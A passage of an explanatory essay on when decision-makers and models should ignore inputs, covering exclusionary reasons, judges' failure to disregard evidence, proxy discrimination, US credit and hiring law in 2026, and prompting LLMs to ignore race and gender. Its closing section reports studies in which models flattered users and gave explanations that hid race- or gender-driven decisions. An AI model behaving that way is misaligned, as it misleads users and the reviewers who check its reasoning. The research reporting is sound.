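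For a designer, the incentive argument weighs against Frankel and Kartik's suggestion of relying more on inputs that are hard to manipulate. Inputs that people can't change give them no reason to do better. For example, the name of an applicant's school would be in the file no matter how much work went into the essay.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

A judge can rightly ignore a fact that is both true and relevant. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He distinguished ordinary reasons, which count for or against an action, from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

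In one of Raz's examples, a man called Colin has promised his wife that decisions about their son's education will depend only on the son's interests. The promise works like a permit list with one entry. Colin is considering an expensive school, and paying for it would stop him from leaving his job to write a book. That would normally be a good reason to hesitate, but he sets that reason aside because of the promise. He does not conclude that the book matters less, and he may still consider his career so far as it affects his son.

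Excluding a reason is different from giving it a low weight. An outweighed reason could prevail if it were stronger, but an excluded reason is disregarded however strong it is. Under Rule 403, a judge weighs the probative value of evidence against the risk of unfair prejudice, so highly probative evidence can be admitted even if it is quite prejudicial. Lawyer-client privilege, where no exception applies, excludes a client's confession to their lawyer however conclusive it is. A designer can likewise penalise a model for using an input, so that the model still uses it if the gain in accuracy is large enough, or withhold the input altogether.

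The law can also exclude evidence from one decision but allow it in another. If the police kept questioning a suspect after he asked for a lawyer, a judge may use his confession to decide whether they broke the rules, but not to decide whether he is guilty. On Raz's account, the judge may remember the confession but must not act on it when deciding guilt. Raz's distinction explains what an exclusion does, but each exclusion still needs its own justification, such as better incentives or more accurate verdicts.

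### Whether a correlation can be a reason

Another justification is that a verdict must rest on the right reasons as well as reach the right result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that this rules out AI judges, however accurate they become. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write by tracking every particle in the universe. A "syntax monster" makes equally perfect predictions from patterns in earlier texts. Each announces that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can cite only the positions of particles, and the monster only the regularities among words, so neither even attempts to justify the order.

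Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that any system working from statistical correlations is in the same position. This matters for a judgment, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it also matters for decisions such as loans if the decision-maker owes people a similar justification. It would not matter for an economic forecast, because economists also base their forecasts on correlations.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, by contrast, sees little reason to prefer a human judge for most legal questions if an AI judge can write persuasive opinions. The AI would have to give reasons that support its decision, but would not have to explain how it reached it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such reasons had nothing to do with the actual basis of the decision, and that a bystander could have supplied them afterwards. In hard cases, several outcomes may be defensible, and the chosen outcome then owes part of its authority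 to the process that produced it.

Administrative law gives this reply some support. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency had given when it made the decision, and rejected justifications that the agency's lawyers devised later. This shows that a verdict's real basis matters, but not that a correlational system can never have a proper basis for its verdicts.

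That further claim seems weaker. One objection is that human judgment also arises from brain processes that have nothing to do with justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that conscious reasoning is a higher-level phenomenon, which most philosophers think can't be reduced to the underlying biology, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. Yet Ebrahimi Afrouzi also allows that machines might be conscious, understand what they write and engage in moral reasoning. If a machine could do all that, it is hard to see why a statistical description of its workings would rule out describing them in terms of reasons too. The thought experiment stipulates that the syntax monster can do nothing but correlate. Whether the same is true of a particular AI system is partly an empirical question.

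Part of the worry can be tested by changing the facts of a case. The verdict should stay the same when irrelevant facts change, which is called counterfactual invariance, and should respond correctly when legally relevant facts change. A system that passed both tests would at least depend on the right facts, although it might not treat them as reasons. The scholarship model would fail the first test because it gives weight to surnames.

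Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, treats accuracy as the most important goal of civil procedure and asks how one could show that a robot judge is more accurate than a human one. The clearest example comes from baseball, where human umpires get about 8% of ball-and-strike calls wrong and even critics of the robot umpire concede that it is more accurate. People still don't fully agree on the standard for a correct call. A pitch that barely clips the bottom of the strike zone is arguably a strike under the written rule, but human umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. Somebody has to choose between these standards before anyone can measure the machine's accuracy, and legal cases often involve deeper disagreements of this kind.

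### Knowing what counts

People also have an interest in knowing what others will judge them on. Someone who doesn't know that an input matters can't take it into account beforehand or challenge an error in it afterwards. This is a good objection to secret inputs, but disclosure may be enough to meet it without a ban. Under Rule 404, for example, a prosecutor who wants to use evidence of a defendant's other crimes for a permitted purpose must normally give written notice before trial and explain how the evidence serves that purpose, so that the defendant has a chance to answer.

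Disclosing a model's inputs is harder when there are thousands of them, and disclosure can help people game those inputs. A permit list is a practical compromise because the foundation can tell applicants that it marks accuracy, argument and clarity without publishing the exact weights. A block list gives applicants much less guidance, since it covers only a few of the things that will not count.

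### Whether judges can disregard what they know

All these exclusions assume that the decision-maker either never learns the excluded fact or can set it aside. Jurors often struggle to set facts aside. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, found that inadmissible evidence affected verdicts and that telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Explaining the ruling may help, depending on the reason given. A passage quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* reports that instructions to disregard evidence favouring the prosecution worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegally obtained.

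Many courts assume that judges do better. Wistrich and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Each judge decided several short cases. In each case, some judges saw information they were supposed to disregard, and others did not. In several cases, the judges first had to rule on whether the information was admissible.

| Information to disregard | Decision measured | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
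|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Privileged talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
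| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search had found | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after a refused request for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

Where judges had ruled on the information, the last column includes only those who excluded it or refused to use it. The effect of the old convictions was on the border of statistical significance, and the search and the confession had no significant effect. The other differences were significant.

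The settlement case is the clearest evidence that judges can fail to disregard inadmissible information. A teacher had lost an arm in a road accident, and the judges had to set damages for pain and suffering. They read a reminder that settlement talks were inadmissible, yet learning of a low demand more than halved the average award, and learning of a high one nearly tripled it. Both shifts are hard to explain as deliberate attempts to reach a just result. The median award changed less, falling from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rising from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

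The privilege and sexual history results are harder to interpret. About a third of the judges who heard the privileged conversation ordered its disclosure, and 27% of those who read the sexual history admitted it. The last column therefore includes only judges who chose to exclude the evidence, while the comparison group included judges of every opinion. This probably didn't create the effect, since judges who exclude evidence are likely to think less of it, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

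The judges' most striking success was in disregarding the confession, which was strong evidence of guilt because it contained details that only the robber would have known. Of the 54 judges who read it, 53 excluded it, and those 53 convicted about as often as judges who had never seen it. In the search case, judges who knew that the police had found drugs and a murder weapon in a car were hardly more likely to approve the search than judges deciding beforehand whether to issue a warrant. But the samples were small, and the search experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points.

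Wistrich and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern. They doubted that judges simply take constitutional rights more seriously, since judges also value the lawyer-client privilege. Judges may have rules of thumb for common problems, such as an officer who claims to have smelled drugs. Judges may also be more careful when an appeal court is likely to check the decision. In the confession case, they may have known that the confession had influenced them and demanded stronger proof to compensate. The judges were also deciding cases on paper, and Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find it harder to acquit a real person they know is guilty.

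Some judges apparently anticipated this difficulty. In the privilege case, one drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend dividing the work, so that one judge handles settlement talks and disputes over evidence and another decides the case. Jury trials already divide the work in a similar way, because the judge can examine doubtful evidence while the jury is out of the room.

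They also prefer clear rules of exclusion to flexible standards. A rule that admits an old conviction only if it is probative enough encourages lawyers to show the conviction to the judge, who has to look at it to decide whether to admit it. A flat ban gives lawyers less reason to raise it.

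## Forbidden traits and the inputs that stand in for them

A flat ban on mentioning an old conviction works fairly well, because jurors seldom have another way to learn of it. A ban on considering race or sex is harder to enforce, because names, addresses, hobbies and job histories can all be proxies for them. Discrimination law has two relevant rules, one about what a decision-maker uses and one about the results, and they require different things of someone building a model.

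### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or disability. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others, without a good enough justification. An employer who refuses to hire women for a warehouse job because they are women commits disparate treatment. If the employer requires everyone to be able to lift 50 kilograms, but the job never involves lifting more than 20, the likely claim is disparate impact.

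The American version of the impact rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma and passing marks on two general tests for work outside its lowest-paid department. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that either was related to the work. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, whatever the company had intended.

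Congress wrote the procedure for disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) recounts. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt.

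A builder who worries only about disparate treatment will leave the trait out and avoid choosing other inputs as substitutes for it. The impact rule also requires the builder to compare results between groups, find the inputs responsible for any gap, and justify or replace them. That is hard to do without knowing people's race or sex, but fear of a treatment claim discourages builders from collecting that information.

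*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the two rules seem to conflict. A city has a fixed budget for free rides to court, which keep people from being arrested for missing a hearing. In the paper's simulation, as in Boston, Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city allocates rides to maximize court appearances, it gets 730 extra appearances, and Black residents receive about 30% of the rides. If it splits the rides equally, it gets 710 extra appearances.

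The first plan never mentions race, so it does not obviously violate the treatment rule. An impact inquiry would examine whether 20 extra appearances justify the gap, and whether an alternative such as bus passes could narrow it more cheaply. Reserving half the rides by race would close the gap but would invite a treatment claim. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose a plan, only 19% picked the one with the most appearances.

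### What remains after a trait is deleted

Suppose the scholarship foundation's past readers gave men 2 points more than women for essays that were otherwise alike. Half the applicants are men. The files also record who took physics at school, which 80% of the men and 20% of the women did. Taking physics had no effect of its own on anyone's mark.

A model that receives both inputs adds 2 points for men and none for physics students. The foundation then deletes sex and retrains the model. Men wrote 80% of the essays by physics students, so those essays' marks include an average bonus of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Men wrote 20% of the other essays, so the average bonus there is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The retrained model therefore predicts 1.2 points more for physics students. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, in which an included variable, here physics, picks up the part of the missing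 variable's effect that it predicts.

Deletion cuts men's average lead from 2 points to 0.72, which is still more than a third of the original gap. It also puts a woman who took physics 1.2 points ahead of a man who didn't, although the original readers would have favoured him.

Researchers call this redundant encoding, meaning that the remaining inputs still contain the deleted information. No single input has to be a strong proxy. If 101 features are each present in 60% of men and 40% of women, and are otherwise unrelated to one another, guessing someone's sex from any one of them is right 60% of the time. Guessing the sex that most of the features indicate is right about 98% of the time. An essay contains many such weak clues, so it is not surprising that Islev and colleagues could tell men's and women's applications apart almost perfectly using summaries of the text.

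A block list that names single inputs will miss proxies like this. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson instead search a model's components, which can combine several inputs. They count a component as a proxy if it correlates closely with the protected trait and influences the model's output. The first model gave physics no weight, so by that definition physics was not a proxy until the foundation removed sex from the inputs.

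The definition also distinguishes a disparity from its cause. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that comparing groups' outcomes can reveal an unequal effect without showing what produced it. Both an employer who pleads business necessity and an engineer who wants to repair the model need to know the cause.

### Training with the trait and scoring without it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a remedy in which the builder fits the model with the forbidden trait included, so that the weight on each other input reflects only what it predicts among people who share the trait. The builder then scores everyone as though they had the population's average value of the trait. In the scholarship example, that average is halfway between the values for women and men, so every applicant receives 1 point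 for sex. Physics keeps its weight of zero, and the gap disappears.

Suppose the suspicious input deserves some weight because physics students really do write better essays, by 1 point, in a way the model's other inputs don't capture. The table compares four models by their average squared error in the marks, ignoring random variation and any shift that affects everyone equally.

| Model | Points for physics | Men's average lead | Error if men's 2 points are real | Error if they are readers' bias |
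|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex and physics | 1 | 2.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Sex deleted | 2.2 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Pope and Sydnor | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sex and physics deleted | 0 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.25 |

The last two columns support very different policies. If the 2 points reflect a real difference in quality, the model that uses sex is the most accurate. Averaging sex out is then less accurate than deleting it, but still much more accurate than deleting both sex and physics, which is the comparison Pope and Sydnor emphasise.

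If the 2 points are label bias, averaging sex out recovers the true ranking. Deleting sex alone then does worse than deleting both sex and physics, because physics carries so much of the bias. This agrees with the half-covariance rule, since the covariance of physics with quality (0.25) is less than half its covariance with the recorded marks (0.55).

The method leaves men with an average lead of 0.6 points, because more men took physics and physics helps. It removes the weight physics gained by standing in for sex, but keeps the weight that reflects the effect of physics itself. Under disparate impact law, the question would be whether the foundation should accept the remaining lead, which can't be settled by arithmetic. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes fairness research as having reached an impasse over much the same question of which differences are explainable and which are discrimination.

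If a rich input such as full text reveals sex almost perfectly, it is hard to tell from the training data whether the 2 points belong to sex or to the wording that accompanies it. Training methods that penalise large weights will tend to divide the points between them. Averaging sex out then removes only part of the bias, because the points given to the wording remain.

### Whether the law permits the remedy

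Whether an American court would accept this method depends on what counts as using a trait. An applicant's sex does not affect the finished model's score, so two people with identical files receive identical scores. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex, but this model applies one formula to everyone and adds nothing to any group's scores.

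Anyone challenging the method would have to object to its training, in which the builder consulted the trait to set the weights and could see in advance which group would gain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that explicit consideration of race often receives heightened scrutiny in the United States, a standard that is notoriously hard to satisfy. The argument that the method is lawful seems stronger, because its purpose and effect are to stop the trait from influencing scores. A court could still disagree if it regarded any use of race in designing a selection rule as suspect.

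The builder also needs data on the trait to estimate its effect. A lender may not have that data, because Regulation B, which implements the main federal law against discrimination in lending, limits the collection of some protected information.

In the *Iowa Law Review*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz expect the use of stand-ins for forbidden traits to become a bigger problem with better AI and more data wherever the forbidden trait is predictive, as health is for an insurer. They would consider requiring models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Their other options include requiring that data about protected groups be collected and disclosed, and allowing only approved grounds for distinguishing between people, much like a permit list.

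*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could cap the permissible power of proxies and revise the caps as courts and builders learn more about particular variables. A cap is more realistic than a total ban, since almost any useful input correlates slightly with some protected trait. But it would have to apply to the inputs jointly, or 101 weak proxies would all pass.

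### The case against blindness

Some builders have tried to obey both rules at once. They use the trait during training to choose weights that will give each group similar results, but the trained model does not use the trait when it scores people. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes.

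Using hair length as a stand-in for sex can give a bonus to the wrong people. Suppose women score 1.2 points lower than men on average in an employer's ratings, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair. A 2-point bonus for long hair closes the gap, since it raises the women's average by 1.6 points and the men's by 0.4. But the women with short hair get nothing, while the men with long hair get 2 points. Giving every woman 1.2 points would also close the gap, and the bonus would go to the people the employer meant to help, but the law would treat it as an open preference.

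*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) cites hair length as an example of an irrelevant proxy that these methods can give weight to, and warns that the methods may worsen the injustices they are meant to correct. Lipton and colleagues conclude that such a model indirectly treats the groups differently, discriminates between members of the same group, and generally loses more accuracy than necessary for a given reduction in the gap. Their criticism doesn't fully apply to Pope and Sydnor's method, which also uses the trait in training but doesn't force the averages to match. Their method gives hair length no weight unless it predicts the outcome among people of the same sex.

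Ignoring a forbidden trait can also hurt people when nobody is trying to equalise results between groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used survey and laboratory data on 18,000 American adults to build two models of diabetes risk. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race and ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%.

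| Patient | Risk without race | Actual rate among similar patients | Effect of leaving race out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | Nearly 2% | Misses a useful screening |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | Has a screening not worth its cost |

The blind model would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened who could expect to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of white patients for whom the expected costs exceed the benefits. The model that used patients' race made neither systematic error.

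Equal screening rates would be no improvement. With race included, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients have a risk of disease above 1.5%. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients. The disparate impact rule doesn't require this, since a difference in risk justifies a difference in screening.

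### Replies to the diabetes example

One reply is that the mistakes do each patient little harm. At the threshold, the expected benefit of screening equals its cost, so a threshold of 1.5% implies that screening someone who has diabetes is worth about 67 times its cost. On that scale, failing to screen the Asian patient in the table loses about a third of the cost of a screening, and screening the white patient wastes about an eighth. Patients whose decision changes when race is added tend to be near the threshold, where a mistake matters least. These small losses add up over a whole population, but they are easier to weigh against other harms than a reader might expect from the figure "14% of Asian patients".

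One of those other harms is that a formula that uses race might encourage belief in inherent differences between races, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that many patients from marginalised groups already distrust the health system, and they accept that blinding sometimes does more good than harm. Others hold that deciding by race is wrong in itself, in which case better screening does not settle the matter. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mainly ask that people who impose blinding calculate the harm it does, which seems reasonable on either view.

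A medical model might also not need race if it had a better measurement. If Asian patients' extra risk came from where the body stores fat, for example, measuring fat distribution would serve everyone better, including patients of mixed ancestry whom the racial categories fit badly. Until someone takes that measurement, race may be the best substitute.

The example is also persuasive partly because patients and doctors both want the risk to be right, and a city can screen one patient without turning another away. Many decisions lack these features, including those based on risk scores for reoffending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that gender-blind scores tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. Adding gender would correct both errors, but a man who stayed in jail as a result could object that he was there partly for being a man.

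The researchers trained the diabetes model on blood tests as well as doctors' diagnoses. When they trained a model on diagnoses alone, it underestimated risk most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was one of its inputs. The argument against withholding forbidden traits from a model is therefore strong where the labels closely match what the model is meant to predict. It is much weaker for hiring models trained on past managers' choices, where the last column of the earlier table is more likely to apply.

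### Lending after April 2026

American credit law has recently moved away from the impact rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned discrimination based on sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. From 1977 the regulations recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes those regulations, removed that test, with effect from 21 July.

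The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has examined each discrimination statute separately. The Court has accepted impact claims under the employment, age and housing statutes, partly because their wording refers to effects. It has never ruled on such claims under the credit statute, where the Bureau finds no such wording. The older regulations relied on the statute's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that told courts they could consider the effects of a lender's practices and use *Griggs* as a guide.

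Both sides have a respectable legal argument. The Senate committee plainly expected the effects test to apply, but Congress did not put it in the text. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

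The Bureau received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged, though Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most comments opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule also weakens protection for people whom lenders discourage from applying and practically ends special lending programmes that companies run for underserved groups.

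Lenders still may not discriminate by deliberately using a substitute for a protected characteristic. According to Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, the new commentary covers neutral criteria used as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. Otherwise, lenders have nearly open discretion, limited by a short list of prohibited bases. As quoted in Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, a lender "may consider any information obtained", provided it does not use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis.

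Because the rule requires intention, it covers a loan officer who picks postcodes to avoid Black applicants, but probably not a model that gives postcodes the same weight because they predict recorded defaults. Training has no intentions, and the builder may never have checked for proxies. It is less clear whether the rule covers a lender that tests the model, discovers the proxy and keeps it. Husch Blackwell says lenders may continue to analyse their models for proxies, but they have less reason to do so now that an unexamined proxy carries less legal risk.

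Mortgage lenders have more reason than most to keep checking for disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still permit impact claims (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, said in joint guidance that disparate impact remains enforceable in employment, housing and lending, according to the National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers*.

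### Hiring and the Workday case

In employment, the impact rule is in the statute, so an agency cannot repeal it, but the executive branch has tried to narrow it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The department reasoned that the guidelines made employers liable regardless of intent, and so put pressure on employers to consider race to avoid being sued.

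The department's opinion would make the employer's defence much easier. The employer would need to show only that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiff would have to show what caused the disparity and identify an alternative. Under that standard, almost any input that improves a model's predictions would pass, arguably including one that predicts only because it reveals sex, like physics in the first scholarship example. Under *Griggs*, a requirement had to be related to the job, which is harder to show for such an input.

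The opinion doesn't bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines.

In the leading private lawsuit, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software, which screens job applicants for other companies, discriminated by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024), and more plaintiffs later joined.

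Jill Hughes, one of the plaintiffs suing Workday, alleges discrimination through proxies for disability. According to the amended complaint, hiring tools can identify medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and reject people based on inferred health instead of qualifications. HR Dive reports that the alleged proxies include interruptions in employment. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed these allegations to stay in the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add a new theory, and the judge found that an earlier order had given them permission. She did not decide whether Workday's software uses such proxies, or whether using them would be unlawful.

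An employment gap can stand in for a forbidden trait such as disability. It may reflect cancer treatment, childcare, prison or a bad labour market, or it may mean that someone's skills are out of date. A blanket penalty treats all of these alike. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related and necessary for the business. An employer whose penalty had that effect would have to show more than a correlation between gaps and past managers' decisions. An employer worried about outdated skills could test applicants' skills directly.

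The same ruling let claims under California law proceed. Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on that of the employers who bought its software, holding that a company acting for employers can be directly liable for its own conduct. She also held that California's law can cover screening carried out from Workday's headquarters in the state, even if the applicant lives elsewhere. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law.

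### Data the applicant did not supply

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, on 20 January 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likely success, using information that can include social media profiles, location and internet activity. They say applicants have no meaningful chance to see or correct the result before an employer relies on it.

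The plaintiffs need not prove that the inputs favour any group. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that assemble reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The Act excludes some kinds of information, but much of it concerns notice, accuracy and the right to dispute errors. If Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, the company may be able to keep using much of the same data if it meets those duties. This would help someone whose file contained a mistake more than someone whose file was accurate but irrelevant to the job.

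Eightfold denies the main factual claim. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs quotes the company's spokesman, who says the systems rely on information from candidates and employers and do not scrape social media. The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's marketing, which describes analysing data from public sources such as career sites and résumé databases. Both accounts could be accurate if Eightfold trains its models on public profiles but scores each applicant only on what the applicant and the employer provide.

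In that case the lawsuit, like Pope and Sydnor's method, would raise the question of whether using information in training counts as using it in the decision. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance, since withdrawn, suggesting that collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm could make a company a consumer reporting agency.

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* agrees, and says legislators should decide whether to extend a law written for credit bureaus. It also makes the sensible suggestion that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information. The answer may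 differ between the profiles used to train the model and the application it scores.

### The comparison with Europe

European Union legislation states both rules, so nobody has to infer the impact rule from a statute's history. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment and many goods and services. Under the directive, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. "Necessary" is a stricter standard than the American opinion's "rational, convenient, or helpful."

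Good predictions are not always a defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported it. From December 2012, insurers could no longer use sex to set individual premiums for new contracts. They could still use other risk factors, some of which correlate with sex and so can stand in for it, a problem known as redundant encoding.

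In 2015 the Court considered a case in which location could stand in for ethnicity. CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, suspected widespread tampering in a mostly Roma district, so it put the meters there six or seven metres up, where residents could not easily read them. In other districts the meters were at about head height. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, even though the practice applied to everyone in the district. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, which the company would have to justify. If a model learned from past records to penalise the district, without anyone having chosen this, it would more naturally be a case of indirect discrimination, and the model's operator would have to show that the penalty was necessary.

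## Methods for making a model ignore a feature

An operator who cannot justify a feature's influence has to remove that influence. This is simple when the feature has its own column and no other input acts as a proxy for it, but in text the feature is mixed with everything the model is supposed to read. Engineers can tell the model to disregard the feature, hide it, train the model not to respond to it, edit the model's internal computation, or limit how much the feature can change a score.

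### Telling the model to disregard it

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore the feature. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both since overtaken by newer models. They wrote 65 short cases that each require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a promotion, with "yes" always the favourable answer. Varying each case across two genders and four racial groups gave 520 versions. A further 65 versions left out race and gender and called the person "they". The model's answer to one of these is its truly blind answer, which nobody can observe for a human judge.

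They measured answers in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". At 0 logits the two are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A model that starts at even odds and moves up by 3.85 logits ends at about 47 to 1, or a 98% chance of "yes". The table gives the average distance, in either direction, between a model's answer and its blind answer to the same case.

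| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers, and asking what they would have said without knowing did the most damage.

Yet the same instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. The two results are compatible. Suppose the blind answer is 0, a woman gets +1 and a man gets −1. The average distance from the blind answer is 1, and the woman leads by 2. If an instruction moves both to +3, her lead disappears but the distance triples. Something like this happened in the experiment, where telling the models to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to say yes on average. A lender using such a prompt might treat groups more equally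 and still approve loans that the blind model would have refused.

The remaining group differences were not trivial either. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women when told to ignore gender. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits when it had to answer as if it did not know their gender.

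Distances in logits don't measure how many decisions changed. A move from 8 to 12 is larger than a move from −1 to 1, but only the second changes the answer from no to yes. The figures are therefore good evidence that the models could not reproduce their blind answers, but weaker evidence about how many people would have been treated differently.

Overcorrection was clearer in a second experiment, on flattery. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing up, and always gave the model both sides' accounts in full. They changed only the labels, so the same account was sometimes "my side" and sometimes "their side". GPT-4.1 favoured a position by 9.34 logits more when it belonged to the user. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

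Prompts that work in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job candidates whose applications differed only in signals of race or gender. When the prompt gave only a bare description of the task, four different anti-bias instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. With the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

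Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed this gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer who checked compliance by reading them would have found nothing wrong.

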